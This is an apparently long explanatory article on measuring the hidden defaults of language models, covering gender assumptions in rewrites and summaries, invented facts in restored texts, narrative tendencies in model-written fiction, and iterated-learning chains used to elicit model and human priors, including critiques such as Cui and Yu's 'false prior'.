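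When the input used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender in under 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gender that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". One text used no pronouns for its main person, a social worker, but Gemini's humorous version called the social worker "the nice lady".

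This default is easy to miss because an explicit pronoun almost always overrides it. Both models would score well on a benchmark whose sentences all contain "he" or "she".

Errors were most common with titles and kinship terms and least common with occupations. Kotek and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models on occupations, which dominate existing tests, and that the training has not carried over to other words. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that "Mrs" and "wife" are strong evidence of gender, as Kotek partly concedes in a plain-language account of the work. In one text, GPT-4o changed the pronoun for a "Mrs. Thompson" from "they" to "she" in the narration but left "they" inside a quotation. Overriding the writer's choice is a fault in a rewrite, but the change is weaker evidence of a default than the social worker example, because the model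 could infer gender from the title.

The team also found changes that the experiment was not designed to catch in 2.2% of the data, which the main rates exclude. Some of these changes gave a gender to message writers who had not stated one. In one rewrite, a person who strayed into a national park while hunting "found himself" in a confrontation. In another, a barber's customer became "he", though that rewrite also mentions a beard, which would be fair evidence of the customer's gender if it came from the original message.

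Other changes reflected an assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman. When someone wrote that Emma had broken up with them, Gemini referred to "his partner, Emma". When someone was about to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife", the model's version said that Kelsey would make "an honest man" of them. When Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o wrote "her husband", even though Eli is usually a man's name. The team's example of Gemini changing "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband" is weaker, because the message had already said that Regina would be happy to see "him".

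The models also sometimes removed gender, changing a male florist and a male hairdresser to "they". The team saw this only when the gender went against the occupation's stereotype or the occupation had no gender stereotype. These are scattered examples without a rate, but they suggest that a rewrite can lose an unexpected detail even when the model can see the whole original.

There are no ProText results for newer models. Kotek writes that reviewers asked for more models and prompts, but expects that these would not change the findings. The general pattern may hold, but the size of the effect could differ a good deal, since recent models differed widely when translating from Basque. Google has since retired Gemini 2.0 Flash.

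A model given almost no information about a person has to choose a gender by default. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, seven open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families wrote made-up patient records for 20 diseases. For 14 of the diseases, the ratio of men to women differed significantly from the real ratio in all seven models. The only two diseases without such differences were pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, where biology determines the patient's sex. Statistical significance does not indicate how large the differences were, because even a small difference will be significant with enough records.

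### What summaries drop and what they invent

Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found little sign that summaries mention men more readily than women. Such a bias would make a round trip lose women before the expansion began. They took 683 newswire articles and made 20 versions of each, changing first names, pronouns and titles so that the people read as men or women. Seven models then summarised them: two versions each of BART and Pegasus, older systems built for summarising, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

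Someone's gender made almost no difference to whether a summary mentioned them. On a scale where 0 means equal odds for men and women, the models scored between 0 and 0.04. To check that the measure could detect a real preference, Steen and Markert told the middle-sized Llama to focus on women, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

Among the added names whose gender the researchers could work out, between 81% and 94% were male, depending on the model. Much of this comes from names memorised in training, so the figures alone don't show a default towards men. The articles were real news, and the models sometimes restored an original name that had been changed, or supplied the first name of a politician whom the article mentioned only by surname. Mikhail Gorbachev and George W. Bush appear repeatedly. BART and Pegasus also credited articles to journalists who had nothing to do with them. One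 version of BART named Farai Sevenzo, a BBC contributor, 352 times, often after a stock opening about a series of letters. It probably learned this from its training summaries, many of which must have begun that way.

In the study's best-known example, the same version of BART summarised an article about an executive named Melissa Levin and called her the company's "first female executive", which the article did not say. In all, Steen and Markert found 23 cases of "first woman" or "first female" in its summaries, one of "first man" and none of "first male". The pattern was rare, appearing in about one in 300 summaries of the inputs about women, which made up half of the 13,660 inputs. The other six models showed nothing similar. An expansion of such a summary would still get Levin's gender right, because the summarising step had written it into the summary.

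Summaries can also differ in how they describe the same facts. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, published in 2025, uses social workers' notes on older people receiving care from a London council. Llama 3 swapped the gender in a copy of each note, and a check on sentence and word counts removed pairs that differed in anything besides gender. BART, T5 (another older model), Google's Gemma and Llama 3 each summarised the remaining 617 pairs.

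Llama 3's summaries did not differ significantly between men and women, but BART and T5 sometimes included different facts for each. For example, BART ended a summary about "Ms Smith" with a sentence on her unwise decisions about her care, and left that sentence out for "Mr Smith".

Gemma mostly changed the wording. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men. It described a man with dementia as "unable to meet his needs at home", but wrote that the matching woman "requires assistance with daily living activities". It also more often described women as managing "despite" their impairments. A person expanding the two summaries, or a model with no gender bias, would probably describe a sicker man and a healthier woman, although the original notes were the same. In a full round trip, a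 tester who looked only at the final texts would blame the expansion for a difference that the summaries introduced.

### Families, names and nationalities

Models summarising a conversation may also fill its gaps with guesses. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had linguists mark every unsupported phrase in summaries of everyday dialogues. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries had at least one. Across GPT-4 and Alpaca, a smaller open model, roughly 38% of the errors were "circumstantial inferences", plausible statements that the dialogue suggests but never makes. For BART the figure was 1%.

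In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4 called him "their son", which is very likely right. In another, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary called Peyton "their daughter". This inference has less support, since the quoted lines don't give Peyton's gender and people also say "honey" to a partner.

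Ferracane and colleagues point out that speakers leave out what they both already know, so a good listener has to fill some of it in. They regard many of these guesses as reasonable in casual talk and much less so in a doctor's notes, where a model might turn a conversation about blood sugar into a diagnosis of diabetes. For a test of defaults, reasonable guesses are as useful as bad ones, and the higher share for the newer models suggests that models got better at making them. (It is a share of errors, and GPT-4 made fewer errors overall.)

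Models also fill in names from general knowledge, as when "Biden" in a dialogue became "Joe Biden" in the summary. Steen and Markert cite 2023 work by Ladhak and colleagues in which models invented people's nationalities in short biographies.

### When does a restored text stop being the original?

Deleting text gives a tester more control than summarising it, because a fixed rule determines what is removed. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* applies several such rules to its BBC passages, keeping between 90% and 10% of the characters.

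How much a model can recover depends heavily on what the rule removes. One rule takes out spaces and vowels first, so that "documentation" becomes "dcmnttn", and makes harsher cuts only when necessary. With half the characters gone, only 13.5% of the named entities (people, places, organisations and the like) were still intact, but Gemini restored 73% of the damaged ones. Another rule deletes whole words, mainly common ones. At the same rate of removal, it left 62% of the named entities intact, and Gemini restored only 32% of the missing ones. A name is much easier to recover from its consonants than from the surrounding words alone. The totals after restoration were close, at 76% and 72%, so the overall score doesn't show how much the model had to supply.

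Removing characters at regular intervals, without regard to words, does the most damage. Gemini preserved about 42% of the facts when 70% of the characters were left, and about 1% when 50% were left.

For the rule that deletes whole words, the decline is more gradual:

| Characters kept | Similarity in meaning | Overlap in wording | Named entities present | Named entities without a source | Facts preserved |
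|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 94% | 4% | 93% |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 85% | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 72% | 13% | 56% |
| 30% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 54% | 16% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.19 | 27% | 24% | 12% |

The similarity score is BERTScore, which compares a language model's representations of the words in each text. The wording score is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Claude Opus 5 judged the facts without being told which rule had produced each text.

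There is no sharp boundary, but the study puts the change at about the point where half the characters remain. With fewer, the output still reads well and fits the genre, but most of its facts no longer match the original. The study calls this a "fluent substitute". BERTScore barely falls. In a smaller test, four people judged 54 restored texts and found that 52% of the facts survived when half the characters remained, 21% when 30% remained and only 3% when 10% remained. The texts restored from 10% still scored about 0.84 for similarity. A round-trip test that reports only a similarity score could therefore miss nearly everything the model made up.

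Most of the errors distort something in the source rather than invent something new. The four judges confirmed a baseless claim in only 4 of the 54 texts, three of them at the lowest rate. In one example of distortion, the original sentence stated that Kathleen Turner, Douglas's co-star in *Romancing the Stone*, won a Golden Globe in 1985. Deletion left only "Swash adventure Rom Douglas's Kathleen 1985". Gemini correctly restored the film's title and Turner's surname, added "Michael", which the original sentence did not contain, and wrote that the film "was released in 1985". The deletion had kept the year but removed the event, and Gemini filled in the event that most often goes with a film and a year. The study counts all named entities together, so its evidence on dates is mostly limited to examples like this one.

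The instructions affect how much a model invents. Given a tenth of the original characters and told to restore only the missing parts, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote texts about a fifth as long as the originals. When the prompt stated the original length, it wrote texts of about that length from the same remnants. The study attributes the longer texts to the use of a newer model, but the prompt is more likely the cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short texts under the old prompt. All these prompts also told the model not to add new facts or meaning, so its inventions occurred despite that instruction. A test of defaults should leave the instruction out.

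### What models put into a story

Fiction leaves the writer far more choices than news does. In Russell and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 rewrote stories from published anthologies. The stories average almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about each one, covering plot, characters, setting and style. People who checked 240 of these answers agreed closely with the model.

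| Feature of the story | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Main character's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Ends in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Morally ambivalent main character | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion shown through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Names specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

Models given only a premise tend to supply a main character with clearer morals, a single plotline, and an ending in which that character makes a decision and learns from it. They describe a tightening chest where a human author is more likely to write that someone "felt afraid". They also avoid naming real places, brands and books. These findings are the best available evidence on defaults for motives and endings, and they come from newer models than the gender studies do.

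A program that used only such narrative choices, and no features of style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human stories from the models'. Editing out clichés and overwritten passages barely helped the models' stories pass as human. On a set of Gemini's stories, the score fell from 95.5 to 93.9.

Some of these differences may not come from the expansion. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote every premise, and a premise that describes one clear line of action encourages a story without subplots. The five models' stories would then be alike partly because they started from the same premises. The human stories are also a demanding comparison, since editors had picked them for anthologies, perhaps for being unusual. Models may also remember stories from training, but removing the stories they had probably memorised did not change the result.

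Differences between the five models are easier to interpret, because all five worked from the same premises, so the differences must come from the models. Gossip drives the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories and in 44% to 55% of those from other sources. Claude's stories escalate the least and tend towards quiet endings and epilogues, while 88% of Gemini's stories have a bleak or oppressive setting.

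## Why would repeating the trip bring out a prior?

One round trip reveals only a posterior, which mixes the prior with evidence, but repeating the trip can separate the two. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved this for language learning in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They studied a chain in which each person learns a language from an earlier learner, and showed that, under certain conditions, the starting language eventually stops mattering and the learners' prior alone determines how often each language appears.

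In their set-up, a learner sees data d, such as a few sentences, and chooses a hypothesis h about the language behind them. The learner then produces new sentences, which become the data for the next learner. The learners can be different people, or one person or model can take every turn.

### The proof

Each turn has two steps.

1. The learner sees d and draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior, p(h | d).
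2. The learner draws new data from the likelihood, p(d | h), and passes them on.

Suppose that at some point the hypotheses already follow the prior, so that each h has probability p(h). The data that learners produce from them then have the probabilities

p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), summed over all h

The next learner chooses a particular hypothesis h′ with probability

Σ p(h′ | d) p(d), summed over all d

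By Bayes' rule, p(h′ | d) p(d) equals p(d | h′) p(h′). The sum therefore becomes

Σ p(d | h′) p(h′) = p(h′)

because the probabilities of all the possible data under h′ add up to one. So if one learner's hypotheses follow the prior, the next learner's do too. Mathematicians call such a distribution stationary.

Each hypothesis depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. A standard theorem guarantees that a Markov chain with finitely many states approaches a single stationary distribution from any starting point, if it can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period.

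Griffiths and Kalish also noticed that the two steps match an existing statistical procedure, the Gibbs sampler. It draws samples from a joint distribution by redrawing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. Here the joint distribution is p(d, h) = p(d | h) p(h). The sampler redraws h from p(h | d), then d from p(d | h), and repeats, as the learners do. The distribution of data-hypothesis pairs converges to p(d, h), so the distribution of hypotheses alone converges to the prior, p(h).

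The intuition is simple enough. The seed supplies evidence once, whereas the prior influences every turn.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" broadly, as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, whether because of limited memory or for some other reason.

### An example with two answers

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner sees one cue, either a or b, which matches the previous learner's answer 70% of the time. The posterior for A is then

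p(A | a) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.903

p(A | b) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.632

If the previous answer was B, the next learner sees cue a 30% of the time and cue b 70% of the time, so the chance of A is

0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 ≈ 0.713

If the previous answer was A, the chance of another A is

0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 ≈ 0.822

A chain that starts from B therefore has a 0.713 chance of being at A after one step. After two steps the chance is

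0.713 × 0.822 + 0.287 × 0.713 ≈ 0.791

After three steps the probability of A is 0.799, and in the limit it is 0.8, the prior. A chain that starts from A approaches 0.8 from above, reaching 0.822 after one step and 0.802 after two.

The tester has to count the answers and ignore the cues. In the long run 62% of the cues are a, because the cue frequencies depend on both the prior and how unreliable the cues are.

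### How information loss sets the speed

In this example, each step multiplies the distance from the prior by the difference between the two chances above, 0.822 − 0.713 ≈ 0.109. A more reliable cue makes this factor larger, so the chain approaches the prior more slowly. In the table, the prior is always 0.8, every chain starts from B, and only the cue's reliability varies.

| How often the cue is right | Chance of A after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | Steps to come within 0.01 of the prior |
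|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.713 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.374 | 0.573 | 0.766 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.048 | 0.094 | 0.215 | 71 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Repeating the trip is useful when the cue carries some information but is imperfect. If the cue is right only half the time, it carries no information, as when a Finnish sentence keeps no cue to gender. A single trip then already samples from the prior, and repeating it only adds samples. If the cue is perfect, each learner copies the last, and the chain stays at its starting value.

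Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations of a small artificial language. When each learner saw more sentences, each hypothesis lasted longer in the chain, but its overall frequency still matched the prior.

A chain that changes slowly can easily look as if it has settled. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, a chain started at B would have only a 0.37 chance of being at A after ten steps, and someone watching a single chain would mostly see long runs of one answer. The obvious precaution is to start chains from very different seeds and check that they end up alike.

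The amount of information affects only the speed because nothing new enters the chain. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) simulated chains in which each learner also makes a new observation of the world and passes on a compressed belief. Channel capacity changed the outcome in these chains. After 20 generations, learners who could pass on two or three bits had less accurate beliefs than learners who could pass on nothing, and raising capacity above about nine bits barely improved accuracy further. The theorem would also not cover a round-trip chain that shows the model part of the original at every step.

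### What the proof assumes

The theorem needs five things.

- **One prior.** Every learner must have the same prior over the same hypotheses. A language model with fixed weights is a good candidate if each step starts a fresh session. Training a model on its own output, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) do in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, changes the weights and is a different process.
- **One source.** Each learner must learn from a single predecessor. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, showed that when people learn from several others at once, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone.
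- **The right likelihood.** Learners must interpret the data using the same probabilities that produced them.
- **Sampling.** Learners must draw from the posterior and not simply take its most probable answer.
- **No traps.** The chain must be able to reach every hypothesis from every other.

A wrong likelihood is hard to detect. In the two-answer example, if the cue is right 70% of the time but learners treat it as right 90% of the time, the chain settles at 0.69 for A. With the two rates swapped, it settles at 0.84. In both cases, chains started from A and B settle at the same figure, so comparing them would not reveal that the figure is wrong.

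Traps are common in text. For example, if the phrase "software engineer" stays in the text through every trip, the chain can never reach a sentence about a nurse, and at best it will reveal the model's prior about software engineers.

### When learners pick the likeliest answer

A learner that always chooses the more probable hypothesis behaves differently in a chain. In the example with a 70% cue, A has a probability of 0.903 after one cue and 0.632 after the other, so this learner always chooses A. The chain reaches A in one step and stays there, and the tester records a prior of 1.0 for A instead of the true 0.8.

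This exaggeration depends on a weak cue. If the cue is right 90% of the time, cue b lowers the probability of A to 0.31, and the learner chooses B. The learner then always follows the cue, which is wrong equally often in both directions, so the chain spends half its time at A and half at B. Any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result, so in this range a maximiser's chain understates the prior, and the tester can't recover it.

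A temperature between 0 and 1 puts a language model between these two kinds of learner. If a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the choice between A and B as it does the choice between words, the 70% example settles at about 91%. A tester who lowers the temperature to get tidier answers will therefore also get a more extreme prior.

Griffiths and Kalish could give only a rough rule for maximisers in general. The chain tends to favour hypotheses with high prior probability, and how strongly it does so depends on the data and on how much the hypotheses overlap. A deterministic learner may not be using a prior at all. Cui and Yu (2025) show in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a deterministic learner that merely repeats the proportion it has just seen can still produce a distribution that looks like a prior.

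### Tests on people

Nobody knows in advance whether people meet these conditions, so psychologists tested the prediction with chains of human learners. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) describe an experiment they published in 2007, in which 288 students learned how one quantity depends on another. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and set the height of a vertical bar to match it according to a hidden rule. They did 50 trials with feedback and then 50 without, and their answers from the second set became the training examples for the next person.

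In each of 32 chains of nine people, the first person learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. The answers in 28 chains settled on a rising line, which earlier research had found to be the easiest rule to learn. Three chains settled on a falling line and one had not settled by the end, although Lewandowsky and colleagues later wrote that chains from all four starting points "reliably converged" on a rising line. Two of the three chains that settled on a falling line had also started from one. The three chains may reflect a small prior probability for falling lines, or nine people may have been too few to remove the influence of the starting data, since 50 examples give each learner a lot of evidence.

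The only independent measure of the prior in that experiment was which rules people find easy. In the 2009 study, 35 people in Australia and the United States estimated everyday quantities whose real distributions are known. For example, they were asked how long they would expect a 39-year-old man to live. The computer then drew a new age at random between zero and the person's answer, and later asked the same question about a man of that age. Each person completed eight chains of 20 questions, on subjects including film takings, poem lengths and pharaohs' reigns. The questions from all eight chains were mixed together, and each chain began from one of five starting values.

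Within one to four questions, Lewandowsky and colleagues could no longer detect a significant difference between seeds. This is a lenient test of whether the seed's effect had disappeared, because there were about seven people per seed and the threshold for significance was strict. They then compared the last ten answers in each chain with the answers that Bayesian learners who knew the real distributions would have given to the same questions. For the six topics with usable real-world figures, the fit (r²) averaged 0.93.

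That number overstates how well the theory fits. It compares answers sorted by size with predictions sorted by size, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The questions behind the predictions also came from the participants' own earlier answers. In a direct comparison with the real distributions, the spread of the answers was off for pharaohs and film takings, and the shape was off for film lengths and cake baking times. Still, the same people moved towards very different distributions for different subjects, which fatigue or a general liking for easy answers would not explain.

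The chains were more decisive against a rival theory suggested by Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, in which each person remembers only a couple of examples and answers with the smallest one above the number in the question. Someone who remembered men dying at 70 and 89 would soon answer 70, and would then keep answering 70 because every later age in the chain would be below it. People did not get stuck in this way. Over the last ten questions about film takings, their answers rose by an average of 0.86 for each extra unit in the question, and only one of the 35 people gave answers that did not rise with the number in the question.

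Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that people behave as if they know the real distributions and sample from the posterior. They added that no one can observe people's prior separately from how they choose answers. A different prior combined with a different way of choosing answers could produce the same chain.

Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, give the clearest case of a chain revealing something a single trip hides. They showed 30 people six objects, ten times each. Each object had two invented names, and the split between them over the ten showings ranged from 0–10 to 5–5. People then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they roughly copied the proportions. They chose a name 3.6 times if it had appeared three times, and 0.9 times if it had appeared once. Only six people used just one of the two names for each object.

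Reali and Griffiths then ran ten chains of five people, with each person's choices setting the proportions for the next. By the fourth person, every object in every chain had just one name.

Chance alone could eventually make naming consistent, because a name that drops out never comes back, but it would be slow. If people copied the proportions of names with only random error, the probability that two uses of an object's name differ would, on average, still be about two thirds of its starting value after four generations. So people must have had some preference for consistent naming, too weak to stand out in one generation.

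A model of learners who sample fitted the choices better than a model of learners who maximise, giving each person's next count an average probability of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for the maximising model. The sampling model's best-fitting prior put nearly all its weight on using one name almost exclusively. Even with that prior, the model would keep about 45% of the variety after four generations, so people became consistent faster than it predicts.

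Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains, using coin tosses, to test whether the method itself pushes every chain to an extreme. The experimenter secretly swapped in a two-headed or two-tailed coin so that the first person in each chain saw nine heads and one tail, or the reverse. Each person then predicted ten more tosses, and those predictions set the tosses for the next person. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even split, as expected if people believe that most coins are fair. In the tenth, the first person predicted all tails, and the people who followed also gave extreme predictions. They may have decided that this coin was biased, which would be reasonable if they saw only tails.

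### Why paraphrase fits the theorem less well than prediction

In a prediction task, the tester carries out the second step of each turn and knows the likelihood exactly. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 about lifespans, for example, they drew each new age uniformly at random between 1 and the model's last answer, which assumes that one is equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. But the model may not interpret the question the same way. If the wording suggested a hospital patient, the model might reasonably assume that the man was near the end of his life, and the chain would converge to the wrong distribution.

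In a translation chain, nobody draws new evidence between trips. In the earlier example, a cue in the Finnish raised the probability of "she" from 0.2 to 0.43. If that cue is a phrase that survives every trip, the model has the same evidence each time and will write "she" 43% of the time on the hundredth trip, just as on the first. To bring out the 0.2, someone would have to replace the phrase after each trip with a new one, drawn to suit the pronoun the model had just written. If the tester instead counts the phrase as background, 0.43 is already the prior, and one trip is enough to find it.

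A paraphrase chain fits the theorem's assumptions even less well. One could treat a text's meaning as the hypothesis and its wording as the data, but nobody knows how probable each wording is for a given meaning, so a tester can't check whether the model uses the same probabilities to interpret texts as to write them. The instruction to preserve the meaning also encourages copying, which makes the chain slow, like the one with the 99% cue. The chain may well settle down, and chains from different seeds may even end at the same attractor, but the proof gives no reason to call that attractor the model's prior.

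## Do repeated trips recover the priors of language models?

The main attempts to recover a language model's prior have used prediction chains, which come closer to the theorem's conditions than paraphrase chains do. An earlier attempt, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), ran chains of whole sentences on BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Most newer models write from left to right, so anyone can sample sentences from them directly. BERT has no such direct method, so the paper used chains to sample its sentences.

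### Sentences from BERT

Each step hid one randomly chosen word of a sentence and had BERT draw a replacement according to its probabilities. The other words stayed in place and gave BERT strong cues. After thousands of steps, little or nothing of the original sentence was left.

The random choice of position matters because BERT's predictions for different positions can be inconsistent. For example, there may be no single distribution over whole sentences that gives both its probability of "salt" next to "pepper" and its probability of "pepper" next to "salt". If a tester visits the positions in a fixed order, the chain still settles into a distribution, but which one can depend on the order. Visiting positions at random gives a single distribution, which in theory approaches that of the training text as the model's predictions improve.

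The chains also got stuck, and some repeated one sentence for 5,000 rounds. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", for example, none of those three words was likely to change while the other two stayed. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore gave each round a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding every word and starting again. They also discarded the first 1,000 rounds and then kept one sentence from every 500.

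The study collected 5,000 sentences of 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared them with BERT's training text, Wikipedia and a collection of books. The rankings of words by frequency had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.83 for words that appeared more than ten times. The collected sentences had slightly too many nouns, too few verbs and prepositions, and a somewhat simpler structure.

People noticed larger differences. About a thousand participants rated 4,040 sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). BERT's short sentences scored about 10 points below Wikipedia's, and its longer ones did even worse. The odd ones included "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters" and "The newspaper is published weekly and biannually." Grammar, length and BERT's own score for a sentence together explained only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, so the chains had revealed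 faults that the usual statistics don't capture.

Yamakoshi and colleagues also tried a second sampling method, which used the same word predictions but accepted or rejected each change based on an overall score for the sentence. Its word ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the training text, and people rated its short sentences 15 points lower. So one model yielded two different "priors", depending on the procedure. Comparison with the training text gave a reason to prefer the first, but testers have no similar standard for most questions they might ask a newer model.

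### GPT-4 and the lifespan chain

Zhu and Griffiths replaced the hidden word with a question. The published version of their paper identifies the model as the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo. For each task, they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1. They wanted quick, intuitive answers, so their prompts told the model to give only a single value.

Their illustration of the lifespan task goes like this:

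1. The model reads about a random 20-year-old man and predicts that he will reach 65.
2. The tester draws a new age between 1 and 65, and gets 51.
3. The model predicts that a 51-year-old will reach 78.
4. The tester draws an age between 1 and 78, and gets 32.
5. The model predicts 89, and the tester draws the next age between 1 and 89.

Only the age passes from one step to the next, and the model never sees its earlier answers. A Bayesian who learns that the man is 51 rules out every lifespan below 51. The likelihood that Zhu and Griffiths chose treats every age up to the lifespan h as equally probable, so each remaining lifespan also gets a weight of 1/h. For example, the probability that the man is 51 is 1/60 if he lives to 60 and 1/100 if he lives to 100.

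The lifespan chains settled after two steps by Zhu and Griffiths's statistical test, cake baking times after three, film lengths after five, pharaohs' reigns after eight, poem lengths after ten and film takings after eleven, one step before the chains ended. The most common answers matched those from the human chains of Lewandowsky and colleagues, though Zhu and Griffiths compared them by eye because the human data were available to them only as published graphs. The largest difference was for pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate, probably because they think of modern lifespans. GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

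The choice of likelihood is a weak point here, and *PriorProbe* (2026) raises the same concern about chains with people. For lifespans, a mismatch between the tester's likelihood and the model's could shift the result. Asked about a 51-year-old, a model might, like a life table, drop the lifespans below 51 and keep the rest in their original proportions, without weighting each lifespan h by 1/h. The chain then settles on h × p(h) instead of the prior p(h), so long lives turn up too often.

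With a mean lifespan of 78 and a standard deviation of 15, this would raise the mean only to about 81. The effect would be much larger for film takings. Suppose nine films in ten take $10 million and the tenth takes $1,000 million. A model that knew this distribution perfectly and answered in the life-table way would produce a chain that gave the $1,000 million figure 92% of the time.

The results also vary between versions of GPT-4. *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024) is a small independent rerun of the cake task. In it, an earlier GPT-4 Turbo produced a distribution much like the original, which had one main peak at 30 minutes, but GPT-4o's answers clustered at 30, 45 and 60 minutes.

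### Does the recovered prior predict other answers?

If GPT-4 uses the prior that a chain recovers, that prior should help predict its answers to new questions. Zhu and Griffiths tested this with a task about cause and effect. They told GPT-4 how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without exposure to a protein, and how many of another 16 had it switched on after exposure. GPT-4 then made predictions for new sets of 100 fragments.

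Its answers gave two numbers, w₀ for the strength of background causes and w₁ for the strength of the protein. If the protein switches the gene on, the probability that an exposed fragment is on is

1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)

so strengths of 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.79. If the protein switches the gene off, the probability is w₀(1 − w₁), or 0.09 with the same strengths. The tester used these probabilities to draw the counts for the next step. Zhu and Griffiths started 25 chains from each of four pairs of strengths, and the chains settled after seven or eight steps. The results looked like those from people, as did results from four other cover stories, one of them about dogs that wag their tails to music.

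They then asked GPT-4 new questions, with 8, 16 or 32 fragments in each group, and calculated what a Bayesian would answer under three different priors. One was the prior from the chains. Another was uniform, which made every pair of strengths equally likely. The third, called "sparse and strong", came from psychology and favours a single powerful cause. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between the calculated answers and GPT-4's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

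| Prior | Error, gene switched on | Error, gene switched off | Correlation, on | Correlation, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the chains | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The table gives only modest support to Zhu and Griffiths's conclusion that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. The recovered prior did slightly better than the uniform one for causes that switch the gene on and slightly worse, by the error measure, for causes that switch it off. A uniform prior is also a weak baseline, since it contains no knowledge about causes. An error of 0.19 is large on this scale, and the recovered prior doesn't capture whatever produces most of it. The new questions also used the same story about genes as the chains, so they didn't test whether the prior carries over to other subjects.

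### Coins, and a prior that isn't there

In the coin task, GPT-4 was given the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 flips of the same coin. The tester turned that prediction into a probability and used it to generate ten new flips for the next step. The runs started with coins that had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads. By the twelfth step, most predictions were close to 0 or 100 heads. If these predictions reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior strongly favors coins that land the same way nearly every time.

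Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's predictions about coins matched human results, but the people in those human chains were choosing between two names for an object. When Reali and Griffiths ran chains with coins, people's predictions mostly moved towards an even split, unlike GPT-4's.

Cui and Yu offer a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to have any belief about coins. Suppose the model just repeats the proportion it has seen. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100, and the tester draws ten new flips with a 0.3 chance of heads. The new count might be 2 or 5, but its average is 3. Each later count also matches the previous one on average, so the average over many chains stays at 3.

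Each single chain, however, wanders until it hits 0 or 10. After 0 heads in 10 the model predicts 0 in 100, the tester draws 0 heads again, and the chain can never leave. The same happens at 10. Every chain must end up in one of these traps eventually. If q is the share of chains that end at 10 heads, the average at the end is

10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3

and so q = 0.3. A start of 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior". It looks like a firm belief in biased coins, but the model only copied a number, and the random draws did the rest.

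This would have been hard to detect in the original experiment. Under copying, chains from the three seeds should end at all heads 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Pooled in equal numbers, they form a symmetrical U shape, much like the one Zhu and Griffiths report. Plotting each seed separately would have shown whether the split depended on the seed.

Their convergence test didn't help either, because it put the coin chains' convergence at the first step, although the distribution kept spreading towards the extremes afterwards. The Mann–Whitney test they used mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, so it can easily miss a distribution that spreads equally in both directions.

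### The seed test

Unlike a true prior, the false prior depends on where a chain starts, so Cui and Yu propose starting chains from different seeds and comparing where they end. They tried every start from 0 to 10 heads on six models, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1.

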